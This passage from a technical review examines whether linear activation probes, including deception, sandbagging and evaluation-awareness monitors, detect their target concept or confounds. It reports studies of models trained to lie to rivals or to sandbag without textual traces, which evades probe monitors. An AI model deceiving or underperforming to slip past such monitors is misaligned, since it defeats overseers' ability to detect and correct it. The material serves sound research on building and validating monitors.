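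The overlap can be large because the probe reads activations from the wrong place in the network. Abdelwahab and colleagues' density curves for ambition separated at the last token but coincided when they averaged the activations in the same layer. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining token activations across 17 concepts. For six concepts of medium difficulty, the best method's AUROC was 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token's. If the probe's outputs for each class are normally distributed with equal variance, raising the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 would reduce the overlap from 0.62 to 0.44.

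The information may also appear only later in the text. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, probed Llama-3.1-8B for a type of failure in which the model usually answers a medical question correctly but goes wrong in a long chain of reasoning. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 54% at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and 62% at the end of the answer. Chance is 50%.

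**Too little training data.** Suppose activations vary equally and independently in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the true class means are four units apart. The best possible probe has an overlap of 0.05. A difference-of-means probe has to estimate its direction from n examples per class, and sampling noise in all the other dimensions pulls that direction away from the right one. Its d′ on new data is about

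d′ ≈ 4² / √(4² + 2 · 4,096/n)

This gives an overlap of about 0.78 with 10 training examples per class, 0.42 with 100 and 0.10 with 1,000. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the loss is usually smaller. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that adding many more negative examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on two datasets when there were only 1 to 10 positive examples, but made almost no difference when there were 50 to 150.

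A probe can miss a concept that the network represents in a form the probe cannot read. The best-known case is the Othello network. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that linear probes did poorly at predicting each tile's colour, while nonlinear probes did well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the error rates as over 20% for linear probes and as low as 1.7% for nonlinear ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found a linear representation of each tile's owner, so the poor results for colour did not show that the network had no linear representation of the board.

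Colour was hard to read because it depends on the product of two values. Let m be 1 if the tile belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A tile is black when m · p = 1, and no weighted sum of m and p equals their product. If black and white each move half the time, a probe that reads m perfectly produces identical curves for black and white tiles, with an overlap of 1.

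A nonlinear probe can help identify such cases, but its failure doesn't prove that the concept is absent either. Agarwal found that both linear and small nonlinear probes stayed near chance for concepts such as hedging, causation and contrast, and concluded that the models' representations were the limiting factor. However, the nonlinear probes overfitted their training data, and the method compressed passages of 300 to 500 tokens into a single vector, which could easily dilute the effect of a few words like "because" or "perhaps".

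### The plot as a cheap screen

The plot can at least quickly identify probes that have failed outright. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues distinguish two ways a probe can go wrong. The activations may hold no linearly readable information about the concept, which makes classification poor and the problem easy to notice. The probe may also have learned a correlated feature, in which case classification may be excellent. The plot is a reasonable test for the first problem, and it takes little extra work because the researcher already has the scores.

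Suppose that, before seeing the plot, we think there is a 40% chance that a probe learned the concept, a 40% chance that it learned a confound and a 20% chance that it learned nothing useful. If these three kinds of probe show a small overlap 90%, 80% and 1% of the time, respectively, then seeing a small overlap changes the probabilities to 53%, 47% and 0.3%. The small overlap nearly rules out a useless probe, but it is only weak evidence that the probe learned the concept rather than the confound.

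AUROC would do most of this screening with a single number, and it doesn't require choosing a bandwidth. The density curves add some diagnostic detail, such as a hump of mislabelled examples or two well-separated classes on the same side of the cut-off. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls success with a linear probe a necessary but not sufficient criterion for conceptual validity. That is about right for a probe meant to be used as a detector, as long as the test labels are sound. But the requirement is too strong as a test of whether the network represents the concept, as the Othello case shows.

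The defence therefore works if researchers treat a small overlap only as a reason to test the probe further, and a large one as a reason to check the labels, layer, sample size and form of the probe before giving up on the concept. It doesn't justify ranking the probes that pass by their overlap. When they all separate the classes well, choosing the smallest overlap can favour a probe that separates them better by also using the confound, as in the noisy T + 0.5N example.

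## What appears when the curves are split by a suspected confound, or a third group is added?

Splitting each class by a suspected confound can expose a probe that looks good in the ordinary two-curve plot. Suppose that half the texts in a dataset are deceptive. Let T be 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and let N be 1 for role-play and −1 for everything else. T and N agree in 90% of each class. Three probes score the texts as

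score = aT + bN + noise

where the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Probe | a | b | What the score reflects | Overlap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | Deception only | 0.046 | 0.998 |
| B | 0 | 2 | Role-play only | 0.236 | 0.898 |
| C | 2 | 1 | Both | 0.034 | 0.999 |

Under probe C, a deceptive text scores around 3 if it is role-play and around 1 if it isn't. The two class curves cross at 0, and the share of deceptive texts scoring below 0 is 0.9 · 0.0013 + 0.1 · 0.159 = 0.017. The same share of honest texts scores above 0, so the overlap is 0.034.

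A confounded probe has the lowest overlap, as with the noisy mixture in the previous section, and here it also has the highest AUROC. C has lower overlap than A whenever T and N agree in more than about 86% of the examples.

### Four curves instead of two

The remedy is to draw one curve for each combination of T and N, scaling each to an area of 1. The table shows where the curves are centred:

| Texts | Share of data | A | B | C |
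|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, role-play | 45% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deceptive, no role-play | 5% | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Honest, role-play | 5% | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Honest, no role-play | 45% | −2 | −2 | −3 |

For A, the curves form two coinciding pairs, one for each value of T. For B, the pairs correspond to the values of N instead. For C, all four curves lie in different places.

The two middle rows are the conflict examples. Overlap and AUROC computed on these rows alone are very different from the figures for the whole dataset:

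| Probe | Overlap on conflict examples | AUROC on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.046 | 0.998 |
| B | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.317 | 0.921 |

C now looks much worse than A. B has the same overlap as A, but its AUROC shows that its classes are reversed.

We can also recover a and b from the plot. Among the texts where T and N agree, the deceptive and honest curves are centred 2(a + b) apart. Among the conflict examples, they are 2(a − b) apart. For C these distances are 6 and 2, so a = (6 + 2)/4 = 2 and b = (6 − 2)/4 = 1. We need both distances because a probe with b = −1 would also be confounded, yet would do better on the conflict examples than A does. The calculation assumes that role-play shifts honest and deceptive scores equally. If it raises only the honest scores, we can see that in the four curves but not in a single value of b.

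Real probes can behave partly like B. Among Klein's probes for opinions of restaurant service, the Qwen probes whose ordinary AUROC was within 0.01 of the best scored only 0.44 to 0.69 on conflict examples. A separate test used online comments, with a training set in which toxicity usually coincided with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. Every near-best toxicity probe scored below 0.5 on conflict examples, which means the probes tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups above toxic comments that didn't.

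#### How many conflict examples are needed?

With 200 held-out texts, the example has only ten in each of the two conflict groups. That is enough to detect C, whose two deceptive curves are 2 apart, with a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/90) = 0.33. If b were 0.25, the distance would be 0.5, which could easily be noise. The usual bandwidth rules also smooth a ten-text curve about 1.55 times as much as a 90-text curve of the same spread, so it is better to use one bandwidth for all four curves and mark the individual scores under them.

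If the researcher can choose what to collect, equal numbers in all four groups work better. Klein kept up to 400 test texts per combination and reweighted them to represent different levels of agreement. A researcher can reweight the curves in the same way. If T and N agree in a share ρ of each class, the curve for deceptive texts is ρ times the curve for deceptive texts with role-play plus (1 − ρ) times the curve for deceptive texts without it. At ρ = 0.5, C's overlap is 0.160 and A's is still 0.046. B's two class curves coincide, so its overlap is 1.

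#### Wrong labels collect among the conflict examples

Suppose 2% of the deception labels are wrong at random. A wrong label makes an agreeing example look like a conflict example. Agreeing examples are nine times as common as conflict examples, so mislabelled agreeing examples make up 1.8% of the dataset, compared with 9.8% for correctly labelled conflict examples. About 16% of the texts in the conflict groups are therefore mislabelled.

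This is enough to make a good probe look bad. A's overlap on the conflict examples rises from 0.046 to 0.34, which is worse than C's with perfect labels. But A's curve for deceptive texts without role-play has its main peak at 2 and a small hump at −2, where the mislabelled honest texts lie, while C's has a single peak at 1. It makes sense to check the labels of conflict examples by hand before attributing the overlap to the probe.

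For deception, the right label may be disputed. It is unclear whether role-played lies count, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* presents evidence that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe. A false statement made under such a prompt might be honest, in which case it would belong in the curve for honest statements.

### When the confound always agrees with the label

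If every deceptive text is role-play and no honest one is, then N = T, and A and B both become 2T + noise. Their curves are identical at any bandwidth or sample size. The two middle rows of the table are empty, so splitting by role-play leaves the two original curves unchanged.

Jayabahu built a game with this property. A system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Every rival trial is therefore a conflict example, because the prescribed answer differs from the true bit.

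Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested, then fitted a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC at the final layer averaged 0.006 over three training runs, close to B's 0.002. Another comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B, used one probe fitted under the prompt being tested and one fitted under a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

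However, the reversal doesn't prove that the first probe tracked the prescribed answer. The Gemma model always gave rivals the prescribed answer, so a probe that tracked the model's actual answer would have reversed too. The rival trials can distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks either of these answers, but they can't show which of the two answers a probe tracks.

### Humps, shoulders and tails

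The shape of the ordinary class curves can suggest where to look for a confound. B's curve for deceptive texts has a peak at 2, from the role-play texts, and a hump about a ninth as high at −2, from the rest.

C's curve has only one peak. Its two components are centred at 3 and 1, and a mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation has a single peak whenever their centres are at most two standard deviations apart. The confound shows only as a slightly longer tail towards the honest side, so a smooth curve with a single peak is weak evidence against a confound.

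Smoothing can also remove a real hump. On average, B's hump disappears when the bandwidth exceeds about 0.68. With 50 deceptive texts, SciPy's default bandwidth would be about 0.71, partly because the hump increases the standard deviation that SciPy uses to calculate it. With 1,000 texts, the bandwidth would be 0.39 and the hump would remain.

Too little smoothing causes the opposite error. With 50 texts and a bandwidth of 0.2, one isolated text produces a bump 0.040 high, the same height as B's real hump. Counting the tick marks under the hump helps avoid this mistake, because B's should have about five.

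A real hump or shoulder can have several causes:

- **A confound:** some texts in the class lack the property that the probe reads, as with B.
- **Wrong labels:** these produced A's small hump at −2 above.
- **A harmless subgroup:** blatant lies may score higher than misleading omissions, although both are deceptive. This matters for how many omissions a monitor catches, but it doesn't make the probe invalid.

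Short responses can produce long tails. If a response's score is the average over its tokens, the score of a five-token response is noisier than that of a 100-token one. In the earlier example with independent token noise, the standard deviation of the response scores would be 0.67 for five tokens and 0.51 for 100. A class with many short answers would have longer tails even if the probe's token scores did not depend on length.

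The quickest way to decide between these explanations is to read the texts whose scores form the hump. Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, did something similar with heat maps of token scores instead of density curves. He trained a lie detector on Mistral-7B's activations and prompted the model for facts and for lies. The detector scored two of the supposed lies as honest throughout, but in both cases the model had not followed the instruction to lie. When prompted to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works, for example, its response praised his influence on literature.

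Another pattern turned out to be a confound. On a set of objective questions, the detector rarely triggered except on the ten whose correct answer was negative, such as "Can dogs breathe underwater?" Levy then forced the model to answer "Do you like dogs?" with "Yes" and with "No", and only "No" triggered the detector. One forced question is weak evidence, but the method is sound. Levy noticed the odd group, guessed what its members shared, and then changed only that property. If the guess is tested by splitting the data instead of editing the text, the split should use new texts, because a property chosen to explain one hump will tend to explain that hump well by chance.

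### Adding ordinary chat as a third group

Every example in a two-class plot may have the confound. In tests of deception probes, for instance, the honest and deceptive answers often come from the same kind of scenario. Ordinary chat can then serve as a third group that lacks both deception and the scenario's topic.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the same simple factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a probe to distinguish the two instructions, then tested it on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

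The AUROC between honest and deceptive answers ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. But honest answers in the deception-related scenarios also tended to score above ordinary chat, which suggests that the probe partly detects the topic. Gupta and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

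To see how these results fit together, let N now mark a deception-related scenario instead of role-play. Chat has T = −1 and N = −1. Honest scenario answers have T = −1 and N = 1, and deceptive ones have T = 1 and N = 1. Setting each threshold to flag 1% of chat gives:

| Probe | AUROC within scenarios | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest scenario answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (deception only) | 0.998 | 95% | 1% |
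| B (topic only) | 0.500 | 95% | 95% |
| C (both) | 0.998 | 99.99% | 37% |

For C, chat scores centre on −3, so the threshold is −3 + 2.33 = −0.67. Honest scenario answers centre on −1, and 37% of them exceed the threshold.

Even B, which has no information about deception, catches 95% of deceptive answers with 1% false positives on chat. The high AUROC within scenarios rules out B as a description of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, but not C. The last column, the false positive rate on honest answers about the same subjects, distinguishes A from C. A monitor's users would want that number anyway, because a monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat could raise them far more often in conversations about fraud or security.

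Honest answers may score higher than ordinary chat for other reasons, though. Chat differs from the scenarios in length and format as well as topic. Some answers labelled honest may also be slightly misleading, or the model may have considered lying before telling the truth, in which case the probe might be detecting something relevant. The comparison with ordinary chat shows that the probe reacts to something about the scenarios, but identifying it requires more closely matched groups.

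#### Subtracting the chat score

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used ordinary chat as the zero point of the plot by subtracting each probe's median score on the Alpaca control dataset from all its other scores. This gave a common zero point to the probes they plotted for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment.

In the worked example, the subtraction leaves probe A's honest scenario answers centred on 0 and its deceptive ones on 4. Probe C's are centred on 2 and 6, and both of probe B's are centred on 4. The honest curve's distance above zero shows how much the scenario alone raises the score. Subtracting a constant doesn't remove this effect or put the probes on a common scale, so C's shift of 2 means little until we compare it with the gap of 4 between its honest and deceptive curves.

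Natarajan and colleagues also found large errors in a probe that they trained on Gemma-2-9B with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions. The probe often flagged fiction as deceptive. In one test case, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

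This could explain why the probe's AUROC was only 0.374 on a set of questions that pressed the model to lie about well-known facts. On such questions, the truthful answer goes against the role and the lie fits it. A probe trained with instructions about giving convenient but inaccurate answers reached 0.697. It was the best of the 16 probes on this dataset and was chosen after seeing the results, so part of the gain may be luck. But when the data was repeatedly split in half, the same probe scored best on one half nine times out of ten.

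They also trained probes for jokes, role-play and other non-deceptive behaviour. Across all test examples, the scores of these control probes correlated mainly with one another and formed a cluster separate from the deception probes. This is some evidence that the deception probes don't simply detect role-play, though role-play could still affect their scores.

#### Honest texts that look deceptive

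A third group is a harder test when it shares the suspected cues with the positive class but lacks the intended concept. Gupta and colleagues built several such groups and used them to test two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, one trained on paired instructions and the other on role-play. All the texts counted as honest, so any text that a probe flagged was a false positive.

| Third group | What the model does | False positive rate |
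|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Says something false in an obviously ironic tone | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | Plays a game that calls for false answers | 87–100% |
| Recital | Recites a deceptive line as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Answers with a 14th-century farmer's beliefs | 4% and 96% |
| Alien | Answers as a visitor from another planet | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase, translation | Rewords or translates a deceptive line | Below 36% |

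The contrast between recital and paraphrase is informative because both contain deceptive lines. The words of a lie do not reliably trigger these probes on their own, but speaking them in character seems to. For the medieval peasant, the probe trained on paired instructions has the low rate and the probe trained on role-play has the high one, so the training data clearly matter.

The low rate for aliens offers limited reassurance because the alien may not be saying anything false. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, it correctly names Russia as the largest country. They conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false information or deception-related text rather than an intention to deceive, and limit this conclusion to the probes they tested. The alarms on sarcasm are errors if a probe is meant to detect attempts to mislead, since an obvious joke isn't one, but not if it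 is meant to detect any false statement.

Levy had earlier found similar problems with other material. The detector scored fiction much closer to lying than it scored factual writing, and it also flagged correct code and correct answers to reasoning questions. It barely reacted to opinions but reacted to statements such as "I don't have personal preferences". Levy suggested that it detected anything other than recalling facts, which would explain most of the results, though perhaps not the one about opinions.

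Keeping such groups separate is better than pooling them into one honest class. If 900 chat responses produce 1% false positives and 100 recitals produce 90%, the pooled rate is 9.9%, which describes neither group. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports separate false positive rates for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It gives one rate for "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that are difficult to tell from attacks, and another for harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity.

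#### The tail of the third group

The threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 1% of chat responses, which the overlap between the curves barely reflects. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

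Two normal curves with equal variances and an AUROC of 0.979 would give a detection rate of about 71% at 1% false positives. The observed rate is far lower, which suggests that the neutral scores have a long upper tail or that many falsified runs score only moderately high. The gap could also arise because the threshold comes from single turns while the detection rate counts whole runs. A density plot of the neutral turns beside both classes would help distinguish these explanations.

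Researchers should take the threshold from the raw scores, not the smoothed curve, which exaggerates the tails. Even then, a 1% threshold based on 500 chat responses depends on about five of them.

### Only a named confound can be split on

All these comparisons require somebody to think of the confound, then label it or collect texts that isolate it. Suppose the deceptive texts in the dataset are always negative in tone and the honest ones never are, both inside and outside role-play. A probe that responds only to tone would produce the same four curves as A. The split by role-play would correctly show that role-play doesn't affect the score, but a reader might wrongly take this as proof that deception affects it.

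Splitting the curves by every suspected confound at once soon becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no confounds and the label make 64 combinations, so 1,000 texts would average fewer than 16 per combination, and many combinations would probably have none. A regression of the score on the label and all five confounds needs far less data, but it assumes that their effects are additive unless the researcher includes interaction terms.

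Fixing one confound doesn't necessarily fix the others. When Levy added fiction to the training data as an example of honest text, the detector stopped flagging fiction as lies but still flagged correct code and reasoning.

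## Which baselines and changes of data turn the plot into a test?

An overlap figure is a test only when compared with a second figure. Researchers can get one by redrawing the plot for a probe that cannot have learned the concept, or for the same probe on data where a suspected confound is missing or reversed.

### Any labelling separates the training data

The curves for the training examples are close to worthless as evidence. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of splitting n points into two classes a flat boundary can reproduce. For points in general position in d dimensions, and a boundary with a constant term, the share of all possible labellings is

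share = P(at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin)

Activations in Llama-3-8B have d = 4,096 dimensions, so a probe on them could fit every random labelling of up to 4,097 texts without a mistake. It could do the same for 98% of the labellings of 8,000 texts, 50% for 8,194 and 1% for 8,400.

Real activations are not in general position, but they are often linearly separable. *RAPTOR* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to six datasets at 28 layers each, using the real labels, and 152 of the 168 classifiers made no training errors. With fewer examples than dimensions, ordinary least squares can score every positive example exactly 1 and every negative example exactly −1, however the labels are assigned, in which case the plot would show two spikes.

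### Random labels

A meaningless probe should produce nearly identical curves on held-out data, but how close they are depends on the sample. To see how close they get, a researcher can shuffle the labels of the whole dataset, rerun everything, and draw the held-out curves for the shuffled classes. The overlap will still be below 1; for example, two samples of 100 scores from the same normal distribution, smoothed with the normal-reference bandwidth, overlap by about 0.91 on average.

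Each rerun has to repeat the choice of layer too. With 100 held-out examples per class, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of 0.04. The best of 32 independent uninformative probes would average about 0.58, so a researcher who picks the best layer on the test data should compare the result with 0.58 rather than 0.5.

Training on shuffled labels mainly tests the pipeline. Florian Braun notes that a pipeline that beats chance on random labels has a leak, usually in how it standardises the activations or divides the data. But shuffling misses some leaks. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) describes a dataset with two nearly identical versions of every item, which have opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer fell to 24%. Keeping both versions on the same side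 of the split raised it to 56%. If we shuffled those labels one text at a time, near-copies would get unrelated labels and accuracy would look like chance. Swapping labels within each pair would keep them opposite, which would expose the problem.

As the controls of Abdelwahab and colleagues illustrated, random labels say nothing about confounds.

### Random directions

A random direction is a baseline that requires no training. The researcher draws a random vector w, projects the held-out activations onto it, and plots the density of each class. If many random directions separate the classes as well as the probe does, the probe's small overlap is not unusual.

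Two 2026 studies that used random directions as a baseline got very different results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Random directions gave AUROCs tightly clustered around 0.5 at every layer of six models. Yen found that the middle 95% of AUROCs from random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91.

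Yen altered a year in each biography, then prompted Qwen2.5-7B to break the biographies into single claims and correct any errors. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. A probe trained on other data, in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. This result is not conclusive, given the range of AUROCs for random directions.

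Sampling noise doesn't explain the range, since with 108 and 62 examples it would produce only about 0.41 to 0.59. The likelier explanation is geometric. Let D be the number of dimensions, δ the distance between the class means, and V the variance within a class, summed over all dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the means has a standard deviation of δ/√D, while the spread within a class is about √(V/D). D cancels, so

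standard deviation of a random direction's d′ ≈ δ/√V

This assumes that the variance is spread over many dimensions. If δ is a tenth of √V, 95% of random directions have an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56. If δ and √V are about equal, the range is 0.09 to 0.91, as Yen found. Whole classes that far apart look separate along many random directions. If the scores are normal with equal variances, the overlap would be 0.74 along a typical random direction and less than 0.34 along one in 20.

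With random directions as a baseline, only the spread of their AUROCs is informative. The average is 0.5 for any dataset, because w and −w are equally likely to be drawn and their AUROCs sum to 1.

The result can also depend on how the random directions are drawn. After a correction for testing 21 layers, Yen's probe remained significant at the last layer when all dimensions were equally likely (p = 0.02), but not when the random directions followed the covariance of the claims themselves (p = 0.15). As a reference, Yen also fitted probes directly to the claims. These scored 0.98 to 1.00 at separating restored from copied years, but they also scored 1.00 at every layer at telling which version of a biography a claim came from, so nearly any contrast in this small dataset was easy.

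#### Data sources

Even if the trained direction beats random directions, the data source could still explain the result. MASK and WildChat prompts differ in author, length, format and subject, and the trained direction may have picked up any of these differences, while a random direction is no more related to them than to evaluation awareness. The researchers computed the trained direction from 16 pairs of short prompts ("You are talking to a real user" against a version with an AI evaluator) and from neither dataset, so it could not have learned the sources themselves, but it could have learned something that happens to distinguish them.

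Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for one such property. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from real chat prompts of matching length, and then scored two further groups:

| Prompts | Correct answer | Called "evaluation" by the first probe | Called "evaluation" after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
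| Conversational test items | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe separated its two classes almost perfectly, but it was detecting format. Training on all four groups removed the dependence on format, but the probe may still depend on source, because every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT conversation and every evaluation prompt came from another dataset.

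Rewriting also adds new cues. In some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts, the rewriting model had filled in answers. The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation" before the answers were removed, compared with 94–95% afterwards.

### A classifier that sees only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier as simple as the probe but trained on word counts. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. Logistic regression then fits one weight per word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and always guessing the most common class.

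Many probes for harmful requests barely outperform a classifier that uses only the words in the prompt. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes correctly classified over 98% of held-out prompts when the harmful and harmless prompts came from the same datasets as in training. A naive Bayes classifier, which only weighs how typical each word or short phrase is of each class, got 84–100% right, and usually more than 95%.

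A harder test set gives the probe more chance to show an advantage. In XSTest, safe and unsafe prompts share their alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models with this dataset, always testing on kinds of prompt absent from training. For a second test, Tsatsos trained the probes and the text-only classifier on all of XSTest and scored them on OR-Bench, a separately authored set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The overlaps in the table are converted from AUROC, assuming normally distributed scores with equal variances.

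| Test set | Text-only AUROC | Probe AUROC | Text-only overlap | Probe overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 | 0.67 | 0.29–0.41 |
| OR-Bench | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 | 0.80 | 0.48–0.76 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly detected more than the wording of the prompts. On OR-Bench, their margin over the text-only baseline ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and at their default cut-off they flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt looks harmful, and advises auditors to run a text-only baseline alongside every probe, including on a dataset the probe was not trained on.

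The probe's margin over a text baseline varies a lot between concepts. For sycophancy, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe on Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. But when *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to predict where a model's written reasoning commits to deception, word counts were near chance, while the activations carried a useful signal.

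Comparing the probe with word counts doesn't settle what the probe tracks. If word counts do as well, the probe may still detect the concept, as in the ambition example, but the researcher can no longer argue that the model's computation was necessary. If the probe does better, it may be because it is better at detecting the confound. A language model has learned from its training text that "fraud" and "embezzlement" are related, and a small TF-IDF classifier has not, so a probe could easily beat word counts at detecting the topic of financial crime. The model also computes its activations from the text, so the information that TF-IDF misses is still in the text, but harder to extract.

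#### A stronger surface baseline

To study whether a model saw a text in training, Braun used a stronger baseline than word counts. It combined the average token embedding before the model's first layer, short character sequences, length and punctuation statistics, and the probabilities that a second language model assigned to the text. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.86 on WikiMIA, where the unseen texts are newer than the seen ones, and 0.49 to 0.52 on two pairs of sets drawn from the same source. A probe's small overlap on WikiMIA would therefore be no evidence about the model's memory, and Braun's protocol gives no verdict on that dataset.

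Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does, can make the probe look better only because the baseline is weak. In Braun's simulations, where the model retained nothing, a test based on the largest difference across layers gave false positives in 3% of runs when the baseline had 96 features, the same number as the activations, and in 99% when it had 1,200. A classifier with more features needs more examples, so the larger baseline did worse on held-out data (0.57 against 0.65). Showing the baseline's curves next to the probe's, on the same examples, at least lets readers see whether the baseline is any good.

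### Removing the suspected cue

#### Regressing it out of the activations

A researcher who has labels for the confound can use regression to remove it from the activations. The researcher predicts each number in the activation from the confound, subtracts the prediction, trains a new probe on what remains, and redraws the curves.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* controlled for format when probing for three supposed types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. The researchers took 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive questions, each type from its own benchmark. (Abduction means finding the best explanation for some observations.) A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type every time. After they regressed out the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the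 entire separation.

But the benchmark and the reasoning type are the same variable here, so regressing on the benchmark also subtracts roughly the average activation for each reasoning type. All three classes then have nearly the same mean, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to distinguish them by. The result would have been the same if the activations had represented reasoning type perfectly and had not represented format.

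The researchers acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave for later a milder version that regresses out only option count and length. Their other checks are more informative about those two cues. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly, so option count can't fully explain the separation. They also report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the option count, which seems too low. Only the abductive questions have two options, so such a classifier should get about two thirds right.

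Partial agreement between concept and confound causes a milder form of the same problem. In the earlier four-curve example, probe A's scores are 2T plus noise, where T marks deception and the role-play marker N agrees with T in 90% of texts. The probe ignores role-play, but predicting its score from N alone gives 1.6N, because N usually matches T. Subtracting this prediction moves the centre of the deceptive role-play texts from 2 to 0.4 and raises the overlap from 0.046 to 0.62. We would wrongly conclude that the probe had been reading role-play.

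The remedy is to regress the score on T and N together and subtract only N's contribution, which is 0 for this probe. This works when T and N agree on 90% of examples, provided there are enough examples where they conflict. When they agree on 100%, the regression cannot separate their contributions without new data in which they conflict.

#### Deleting it from the text

Another option is to delete the words that reveal the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out revealing tokens, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 on unfiltered text. If scores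 are normal with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.51 corresponds to an overlap of 0.99 between the two classes' densities, and 0.89 corresponds to an overlap of 0.39.

This is strong evidence that a small overlap on unfiltered text would not carry over to a model that doesn't reveal its sandbagging in the text. It is less clear whether this shows that the probes had learned the wrong concept. A system prompt instructing the model to underperform is good evidence of sandbagging, though a monitor could detect it more easily by reading the text. Deleting the prompt can also change the state that the probe should detect, because a model given the wrong answers without the instruction that led to them may represent them as ordinary mistakes.

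To remove a revealing cue, the researcher has to delete its tokens from the input and run the model again. Leaving those tokens out of the average is not enough, because the activations of later tokens carry information about earlier ones.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing predictive words took the AUROC of malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had lost its only cue should have an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe ranks harmless prompts above malicious ones almost every time, so something in the remaining text still separates the classes, possibly a trace of the deletion itself. The two density curves would have swapped places and might still overlap by less than 0.4.

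#### Deleting the concept and keeping the cue

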